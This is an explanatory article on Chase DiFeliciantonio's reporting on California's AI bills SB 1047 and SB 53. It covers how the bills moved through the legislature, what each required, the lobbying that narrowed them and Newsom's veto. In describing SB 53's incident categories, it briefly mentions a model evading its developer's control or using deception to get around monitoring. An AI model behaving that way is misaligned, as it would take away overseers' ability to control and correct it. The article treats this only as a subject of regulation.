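# Chase DiFeliciantonio's reporting on California AI legislation: SB 1047, SB 53 and the bills around them

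## The reporter, the beat and how a California bill becomes law

Chase DiFeliciantonio is a San Francisco journalist who has written about technology for the San Francisco Chronicle and Politico. At Politico, he covered California's attempt to regulate artificial intelligence. In September 2025, Gov. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first US law on the safety of the most capable AI models. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. State Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills.

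The legislature publishes every version of a bill and every vote on it, but not the phone calls and meetings where much of the text gets settled. Readers who want to understand why an AI law is worded as it is depend on reporters for that part, so it helps to know who the reporter is, who pays for the reporting, and what a news story can and can't establish.

Roush (2025) outlined DiFeliciantonio's career in *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California*, written for Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. DiFeliciantonio is a fifth-generation San Franciscan and a graduate of Loyola University of Chicago. He reported on business and the law for the Daily Journal and the North Bay Business Journal. In early 2020 he moved to the Chronicle, where he covered business, labor and the city's recovery from the pandemic, and then technology and the effect of AI on the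 region. Politico hired him in February 2025 to cover AI and automation policy in California.

The move to policy was a change of subject for DiFeliciantonio. Prowly's *Chase DiFeliciantonio*, an entry in a database that publicists use to find journalists, lists about twenty of his Chronicle stories from 2024. Many cover AI as a local industry or curiosity, with subjects such as a San Jose startup incubator, a chain of news sites with fictitious bylines and a shopping-mall game about losing your job to a machine. Others are about Macy's and an antiquarian book fair. Only a handful deal with government rules, including stories on the state's guidelines for agencies that buy generative AI and on a federal ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices.

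### California Decoded

Politico covers this beat mainly in a newsletter, California Decoded. It first appeared in March 2025 as a two-week preview in place of an existing newsletter, California Playbook PM. One preview issue, *Melania Trump finds Democratic friends* (2025), introduced it as a new daily publication of Politico Pro, the company's subscription service for people who work on policy.

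Politico Pro's sales page, *California policy, from the inside out*, advertises more than 20 journalists across the state, bill tracking, directories of officials and tools for managing relationships with them. Politico promises clients that they will shape the policy agenda as well as follow it. The product is for people with business before the legislature, which explains much of what the newsletter covers, including committee maneuvers, campaign contributions and who has just taken a job lobbying for whom.

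Some issues can be read without a paid subscription. State Sen. Tom Umberg's official website hosts one from December 2025 that quotes him, and the advocacy group Children Now hosts one from March 2026 that quotes one of its staff members.

Emma Anderson edits the newsletter. Roush (2025) reported her appointment that March in *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor* and wrote that her job includes coordinating AI coverage between Politico's bureaus in Sacramento, Washington, Brussels and London.

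DiFeliciantonio held the post from February 2025 until at least December 2025, but it is unclear whether he still holds it. *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025), the newsletter's 10 December issue, does not carry his byline, but its contact list names him as "AI and automation reporter". The list also includes Tyler Katzenberger, who covers technology from Sacramento, Christine Mui, who covers Silicon Valley, and Juliann Ventura. The 2 March 2026 issue (Katzenberger, Mui and Hrehor, 2026) also lacks his byline, but this is weak evidence that he had left, since he was on the team in December without a byline.

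### Why a state's rules reach further

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of that bill, describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Capability is hard to measure, so California's bills mainly identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

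In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan or the law, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts. Without one, the public has only the company's word that it is following its published plan. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says SB 1047 would have required such audits.

A state law on these subjects has national effects partly because of where AI companies are based. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, noted that most of the world's leading AI firms are in California, as Newsom did in his veto message. It also pointed to California's rules on carbon emissions and digital privacy, which affected policy across the country. And when a developer publishes a safety plan to comply with California law, people everywhere can read it.

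California's laws can also have influence outside the state when other governments imitate them. *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 18 AI-related laws that California enacted in 2024 and said the state could influence the priorities of others. When Newsom signed SB 53, Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reported that Congress and other states were already watching it as an example. In November 2026, The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported that Wiener had won the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker.

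Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observed that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. It suggested that the larger change may be in what investors and customers expect, as they get used to seeing safety reports and look for them from startups the law doesn't cover.

Opponents object to this reach, and some want federal preemption, meaning a federal law or policy that overrides state rules. Katzenberger and colleagues reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told a business audience in December 2025 that rules specific to a city, or perhaps a state, "drive people to other locations". He also said in those remarks that he believed in guardrails.

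### The path of a bill

A bill must pass both houses of California's legislature, the Senate and the Assembly, in identical form. SB 53's progress in 2025 is a convenient example of the timeline.

1. A legislator introduces the bill, normally in January or February. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January.
2. Policy committees in the first house hear it. The author presents the bill, supporters and opponents testify, staff publish a written analysis, and the members vote.
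3. The appropriations committee considers the cost. If the bill would cost the state more than a fairly low threshold, the committee puts it on the suspense file, a holding list. It later decides the whole list at a single hearing, often hundreds of bills in an afternoon, with no testimony on any of them. A bill that the committee holds there is usually finished for the year.
4. The full house votes. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0.
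5. The second house repeats the process. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) described SB 53 as facing a critical vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August, two weeks before the legislature was due to adjourn.
6. Late amendments arrive. SB 53 changed on 5 September, and the Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing on the new version for 11 September. Since 2016 the state constitution has required legislators to post a bill's final text for 72 hours before the last vote.
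7. The second house votes, and the first house votes again on whether to accept the changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* gives the results: 57 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September, 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.
8. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law without a signature. For bills that pass at the end of the session the deadline falls about a month later, which in 2025 meant 13 October. In California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the official announcement, the date of signing is 29 September. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so in decades.

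Senators voted 37 to 0 on one version of the bill and 29 to 8 on a later one, so a vote count in a news story means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to.

A governor can also act without a bill. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom had directed state agencies that September to develop AI safety regulations, two years after the SB 1047 veto.

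### Where a text changes out of view

Hearings and floor votes are public, and anyone can compare the printed versions of a bill, but the bargaining that produces each new version happens mostly in offices. On the suspense file, the committee can announce that a bill passes with amendments and give no reason for them. A bill's author can change a clause in exchange for an opponent's silence at any point between introduction and the last vote, and the incentive to do so grows as adjournment approaches. The governor's staff can tell an author what would get the governor to sign. None of this is unique to AI, but the money involved is large. Technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech spends big in California* (2026).

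SB 53 went through several of these stages. Before the August committee vote, Wiener told Bloomberg Government that he was negotiating with the bill's industry opponents. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the AI company Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology firms. The bill was then amended in September. Transformer, a publication on AI politics, reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that the amended bill had no audit requirement and placed obligations only on the state's biggest companies.

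Outsiders can establish that the text changed and that companies were talking to the bill's author, but it is much harder to show which conversation led to which change. The San Francisco Public Press tried to do so in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It reported that a committee withheld any records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff, under an exemption that allows withholding but does not require it. In an interview that November, Wiener indicated that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

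DiFeliciantonio (2025) set out to fill this gap in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*, an account of the negotiations that Politico published by 4 October, within days of the signing. Such reporting relies on people who were present at the negotiations, and most of them had a stake in how the story was told.

### Facts, claims and framing

A news story mixes facts that the reporter established, claims that the reporter attributes to somebody else, and framing, which is the choice of what to lead with and which adjectives to use. A 2024 Chronicle story, which Prowly lists under DiFeliciantonio's name, has all three in its first few lines. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke at Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, where its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, asked him about "troubling bills on our state Senate floor". The exchange is a fact. "Troubling"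 is Li's word, and quoting it does not endorse it. Calling Andreessen's warnings against regulation "heated" and contrasting them with the moderate tone of the day is framing. The reporter also infers that Li was referring to Wiener's bill, and marks this as an inference with the word "likely".

A single paragraph can mix facts with claims, and readers tend to remember both as facts. In the December 2025 newsletter, Katzenberger and colleagues wrote about a hearing on AI and copyright. They reported Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's claim that OpenAI was the only company willing to appear. They also reported that none of the four absent companies answered a request for comment, which they knew first-hand.

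Framing is weak evidence of what a reporter personally thinks. Several people usually shape it, and the December issue has three bylines and credits Anderson for help. California Decoded also has a brisk, jokey house voice that its writers use on every subject. Political newsrooms look for conflict, whatever the bill. Project Liberty, an organization that campaigns on technology policy, quoted Politico's account of SB 53 as a story of "behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions", a description that could fit a bill on any subject. "Landmark" and "rogue AI" in the headline are more loaded, and an opponent of the law would probably have picked neither. But editors write or rewrite the headlines at most news organizations, so the headline is the part of an article that a reporter is least likely to control. A steady slant across dozens of stories under a single byline would be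 better evidence.

There is almost no public record of DiFeliciantonio's own opinions. The one known podcast appearance from this period is *Trump's tariffs are threatening California's cash cow*, a ten-minute episode of the POLITICO Tech podcast, hosted by Steven Overly and dated 7 March 2025. It covered the state budget's dependence on tax revenue from the technology industry. That day's issue of California Decoded promoted the episode in the first person, jokingly called DiFeliciantonio an "AI reporter extraordinaire" and described the tariffs as "sledgehammer economic policy". That last phrase is about the closest thing to a personal view in the public record, and it concerns trade. No podcast, panel or post has come to light in which DiFeliciantonio takes a position on how California should regulate AI.

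## SB 1047 and Newsom's veto, 2024

DiFeliciantonio worked at the San Francisco Chronicle throughout the fight over SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 and Newsom vetoed on 29 September. DiFeliciantonio is known to have written two Chronicle stories that touch on the bill, one on Andreessen's talk at Stanford and one on the veto. DiFeliciantonio may have written others, since the paper covered the bill from its first week and the copies of its February and mid-September stories on other websites have no byline.

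### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Both conditions had to hold, though Legal Dive reported them as alternatives, which would have made the bill much broader. The $100 million threshold counted only computing, not salaries or data. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, training it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

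The bill's safety duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable severity. The Carnegie Endowment contrasted this focus with other state efforts, which deal with misinformation, abuse or discrimination.

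A developer's duties came in three stages.

1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from modified versions, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the plan with limited redactions and show the attorney general the full version on request.
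2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
3. After release, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days and then every year. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. From 2026 it also had to hire a third-party auditor annually and publish a redacted report.

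*California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a Chronicle story reprinted by Government Technology, called SB 1047's shutdown requirement an emergency "kill switch". The developer, not the state, would have held the switch, and it would have had to work only on training runs and copies under the developer's control. A company that had published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not have needed the ability to shut down other people's copies.

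The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction or damages, but civil penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In the same Chronicle story, Wiener said the attorney general would pursue only catastrophic harms, such as those above $500 million. The bill's text was broader, because the $500 million figure appears in the definition of critical harm but not among the conditions for a penalty.

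Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and a developer could not forbid this by contract or punish them for it. The protection also covered contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

CalCompute, the public computing cluster for researchers and startups, was still far from being built. A 14-member consortium would have reported on its design, cost and funding by January 2026, but only if the legislature set aside money in a budget.

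### A worked example: the power grid

Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model in early 2026, using more than 10^26 operations, and releases it. That autumn, hackers use the model to black out a region. If the training had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill's safety duties wouldn't apply, whatever it cost.

The company would have had to publish its safety plan before training began and test the model for this kind of misuse before release. If the tests showed that the model could give precise instructions for attacking a grid, the company could not have released it without safeguards that reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

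The company would have had 72 hours to report the attack after learning of it. The attorney general could then demand the unredacted safety plan and any audit report. The blackout alone would not prove a violation. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, considering the quality of its plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The court would also decide whether the model contributed to the harm, since the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

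If the company had been careless, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $12 million, a small amount compared with $500 million of damage. The company could owe more in damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. A blackout that did $50 million of damage would not count as a critical harm, but the attorney general could still seek a penalty if the company's violation caused the blackout. Victims could also sue under other laws, which the bill left in place.

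### February to August

Senator Scott Wiener's office first announced SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The office promised rules for systems "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today" and no new obligations for startups. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Wiener launches bill to require testing AI tools for safety* (2024) quoted the announcement and one of the sponsors.

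The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Serious opposition came afterwards. In early June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described entrepreneurs stepping up their efforts to stop it. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that by July Wiener was comparing the dispute to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*.

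DiFeliciantonio's Andreessen story probably dates from about this time, since Prowly lists it just after a report on Apple's June developer conference. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the bill's main opponents.

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee took the bill off its suspense file with substantial amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, went through them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He had reason to present the changes as improvements, but the main ones he described are in the final text.

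| Subject | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a board of nine instead of five |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under existing law on false documents |
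| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of a model named as remedies | Neither named; ordinary rules for injunctions |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No developer duties below $10 million |
| Details of tests | Due before training | Due before release |
| Pricing | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Requirement dropped |
| Contractors' whistleblower channels | Contractors run their own | Contractors can use the developer's |
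| Safety plans and audit reports | Full copies to the Division | Redacted copies to the public, full copies to the attorney general on request |
| Auditors | Optional guidance | Binding rules, with penalties for misrepresentation |
| Publicly accessible information | Exempt | Exempt only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |

The last three changes made the bill stricter in some respects. Most of the others gave developers more leeway. The first two mattered most because they removed the risk of a fine for a company that made a reasonable effort and hurt nobody.

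Anthropic had a part in this. In July, the company had offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. It wanted the state to focus on companies that caused catastrophes instead of enforcing standards in advance, and to drop the Frontier Model Division. The committee removed the division and cut back enforcement before harm, although the attorney general could still seek an injunction. Calvin credited conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" without naming any, so the match between Anthropic's requests and the new text is good evidence of the company's influence but can't show how much other companies contributed.

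In a letter quoted by The Verge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. This was less than an endorsement. Anthropic still found some provisions "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives these as the final counts, and the roll call on FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, also lists 48 Assembly members in favor.

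Same-day accounts of the votes differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while Wiener's office gave it as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The office gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Legislators can add or change votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences. The newspaper may have reported the count at the moment the bill passed, since 41 votes is the minimum needed in the 80-seat Assembly.

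Senate votes against SB 1047 rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August version was milder. That summer's lobbying campaign is a more likely reason for the increase than the bill's text.

### The arguments

Wiener argued that the bill asked companies to do what they had already promised. The largest developers had voluntarily committed to testing their models, but nobody could enforce those commitments, and Congress showed no sign of acting. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, backed the bill from its introduction. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued that if an adversary stole a powerful model from a leading lab, the whole country would bear the risk, so the lab's defenses were a public matter. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, also supported the bill, though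 he called the decision a "tough call".

OpenAI responded that this regulation should come from the federal government. According to Fortune (2024), the company argued that state rules would create a confusing patchwork and that burdensome ones could drive businesses out of California. More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that "vague language" could "kill California tech". The California Chamber of Commerce led a business coalition against the bill, and CalChamber (2024) also cited a letter from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

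Few if any of those founders were training $100 million models, as the bill's supporters often said. But many startups build on models that Meta gives away, and they worried about what Meta would do. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. The bill would have required Meta to consider how others might modify a model before releasing it, and a company can't recall weights it has published. Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to the Chronicle. Opponents warned that companies facing this kind of liability would stop building AI or leave the state.

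The amendments met part of this objection. A developer owed only reasonable care and was responsible only if its model materially enabled the harm. But the provisions on cheaply modified copies were poorly drafted. The definition of a "derivative" mentions fine-tuned copies that cost more than $10 million to make and omits cheaper ones, which an attacker would be most likely to make. Calvin assumes in the explanation that the original developer could still be liable for a bad actor's modified version. A company's lawyers would have had trouble saying where its responsibility ended.

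Some Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, which was unusual for state legislation. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight members of California's delegation urged Newsom to veto it, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger would either save* before the floor votes. Rep. Ro Khanna and San Francisco Mayor London Breed also opposed it. After the veto, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted Pelosi thanking Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia, "not big tech", to dominate. Google also thanked him, and OpenAI said it appreciated his commitment to California's lead in AI.

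### The veto

Newsom strongly hinted at his decision on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, where he signed several election deepfake bills on stage. The Chronicle reported that he called those bills "surgical" and worried that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He asked which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

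In his veto message twelve days later, Newsom put more weight on a different objection. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quoted his view that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quoted his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not rule out a California law but said it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

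The same day, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment would lead it. Li, who had questioned Andreessen at Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

The headline on DiFeliciantonio's veto story paired the veto with this academic AI safety initiative, so readers learned that the governor had an alternative. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), which is also accurate but instead shows readers who had wanted the veto.

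Newsom read the bill correctly on small models. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so a cheap model would have been exempt from the safety duties however dangerous it was. This is a weaker reason for a veto, because the remedy would be to cover more models, including those of the small companies that Newsom said he wanted to protect. Wiener made this complaint in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, writing that by the governor's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be amended.

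Judging AI by where people deploy it works well for software that screens job applicants or controls a power station, but badly for the harms in SB 1047. In the grid example, the company released a general-purpose assistant and an unauthorized user created the danger. A rule for high-risk deployments would cover the electric utility's own AI but miss the attacker's. If a model can help with such an attack, somebody has to check before release, when only its training cost is known and not its future uses. The burden on "basic functions" was also overstated, since the safety duties concerned critical harm and did not require a separate review of each harmless use.

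Newsom had a better case on evidence. Nobody could point to a catastrophe that a frontier model had caused, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was a judgment about future systems. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and cited the experts who had helped write it, which is an appeal to authority more than to data. Supporters could fairly reply that a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens.

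Outsiders can't tell how far Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* noted that technology companies had spent a year lobbying against AI regulation alongside the Chamber of Commerce, and Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce were closer to the industry's arguments than his letter was. He evidently didn't consider a size-based threshold disqualifying, because he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

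## The expert report and SB 53, 2025

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the group, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The report took no position on any particular bill. It proposed an approach the group called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders check those disclosures.

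DiFeliciantonio was covering AI policy for Politico by then, but no story about the report with DiFeliciantonio's byline has come to light. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the main recommendations in its September analysis of SB 53:

- Lawmakers should focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.
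- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them. The group's cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protections should cover good-faith warnings about risks even where nobody has broken a law.
- Independent evaluators should examine companies' safety practices.
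- A law shouldn't rely on a single threshold, and officials should be able to change the thresholds. The group warned against thresholds based on the size of the company, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

SB 53 as signed departs from the last two. It requires no independent audits, and its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue.

Wiener had introduced the bill in January, before the report existed. The Senate passed it unanimously in a vote that FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates to 28 May. At that point the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the safety disclosures on 9 July and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which credited the working group. That month he also wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies asking for suggestions.

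### What SB 53 requires

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law covers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

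The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

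A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, responds when it finds them, protects model weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not set a minimum standard for the framework, so a company that writes a vague one makes few commitments it could violate.

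Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies' reports must cover basics such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large companies must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In addition, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

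Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
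3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has come to harm.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
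|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company's own published framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
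| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Plan due January 2026, if funded | Plan due January 2027, if funded |

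SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, even if nobody was hurt. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident, as the law requires, faces no fine under this provision.

In the power grid example from SB 1047, hackers use a company's model to black out a region and cause $500 million of damage. SB 1047 would have treated this as a critical harm. Under SB 53 it is not a catastrophe, because people directed the attack and the damage is below $1 billion. The company wouldn't have to report it unless one of the other categories applied. If the model had carried out the attack on its own, the company would have to report it only if it caused more than $1 billion of damage or killed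 or badly hurt more than 50 people. If the company had lost control of the model, it would have to report the attack if even one person was killed or injured.

### The signing story and the European comparison

Politico published its account of the signing, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, on 29 September. The publicly reposted copy has no byline, so it can't safely be credited to DiFeliciantonio. The story discussed the law partly in terms of Newsom's and Wiener's political careers. Newsom was a likely presidential contender in 2028, and the signing could set him apart from President Trump, whose administration wanted to speed up AI development. Wiener had already filed papers to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Newsom had hinted at his decision the week before, on a panel with Bill Clinton alongside the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

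The story also said some provisions were the first of their kind in the world, and gave two examples, contrasting both with the European Union's AI Act.

One difference was that California makes companies publish their safety protocols, while the EU has them send such material privately to the authorities. This is broadly right, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) drew the same contrast. The EU does require developers to publish a summary of their training content, and companies that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety documents in some cases. Neither is equivalent to California's legal duty to publish a framework.

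Politico's other example was that California requires reports of crimes that a model commits without human oversight, such as cyberattacks, and of deceptive behavior by a model. Politico is right about deception, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. The point about crimes is misleading because the EU defines incidents by their results, which include a death, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An autonomous cyberattack with any of those results would be reportable in Europe whether or not it was a crime, and often at a much lower level of harm than California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

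California was the first to require certain disclosures, but the EU's rules are broader and also cover more models. The EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it lets regulators add models on other grounds.

### What lobbying changed

DiFeliciantonio's long reconstruction, *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*, followed within days. An online bibliography dates it to April 2025, five months before the law was signed, probably because somebody misread the American date 10/04 as 10 April.

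According to the machine-generated abstract in that bibliography, Politico reported that large companies and venture capital groups successfully lobbied to remove third-party audits and raise the revenue threshold. Such an abstract is weak evidence of what the article says, and even weaker evidence of what happened, but readers can compare the claim with the versions of the bill.

Wiener's expanded bill of 9 July had a computing threshold but no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A week later the Assembly's privacy committee added third-party audits, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported, and limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The revenue limit was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the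 committee's July analysis.

By 2 September the threshold was $500 million, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of that day's version. By 5 September the bill no longer included the audits. The committee's next analysis lists both changes among those made "to address opposition concerns". This officially confirms that opponents got the bill narrowed, though the analysis doesn't name them.

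The audits had been in the bill for about seven weeks, and the first would not have been due until 2030. Removing them still mattered more than raising the revenue threshold, because it freed all five companies on the Public Press's list from an outside check. All five remained above the new threshold, so raising it probably exempted few developers in 2025, if any.

The threshold is also hard to explain simply as a result of industry pressure. Gizmodo, citing Politico, wrote that the tech industry had asked for the lighter duties below $500 million. But the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in a joint letter that the bill left out smaller developers, and quoted the working group's warning about thresholds based on company size. These groups represent established companies, which had little reason to want rules that applied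 only to them, while venture capital firms had the opposite interest.

In the same letter, the groups asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty and called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They also argued that quarterly risk summaries held in a state office would attract hackers and foreign adversaries.

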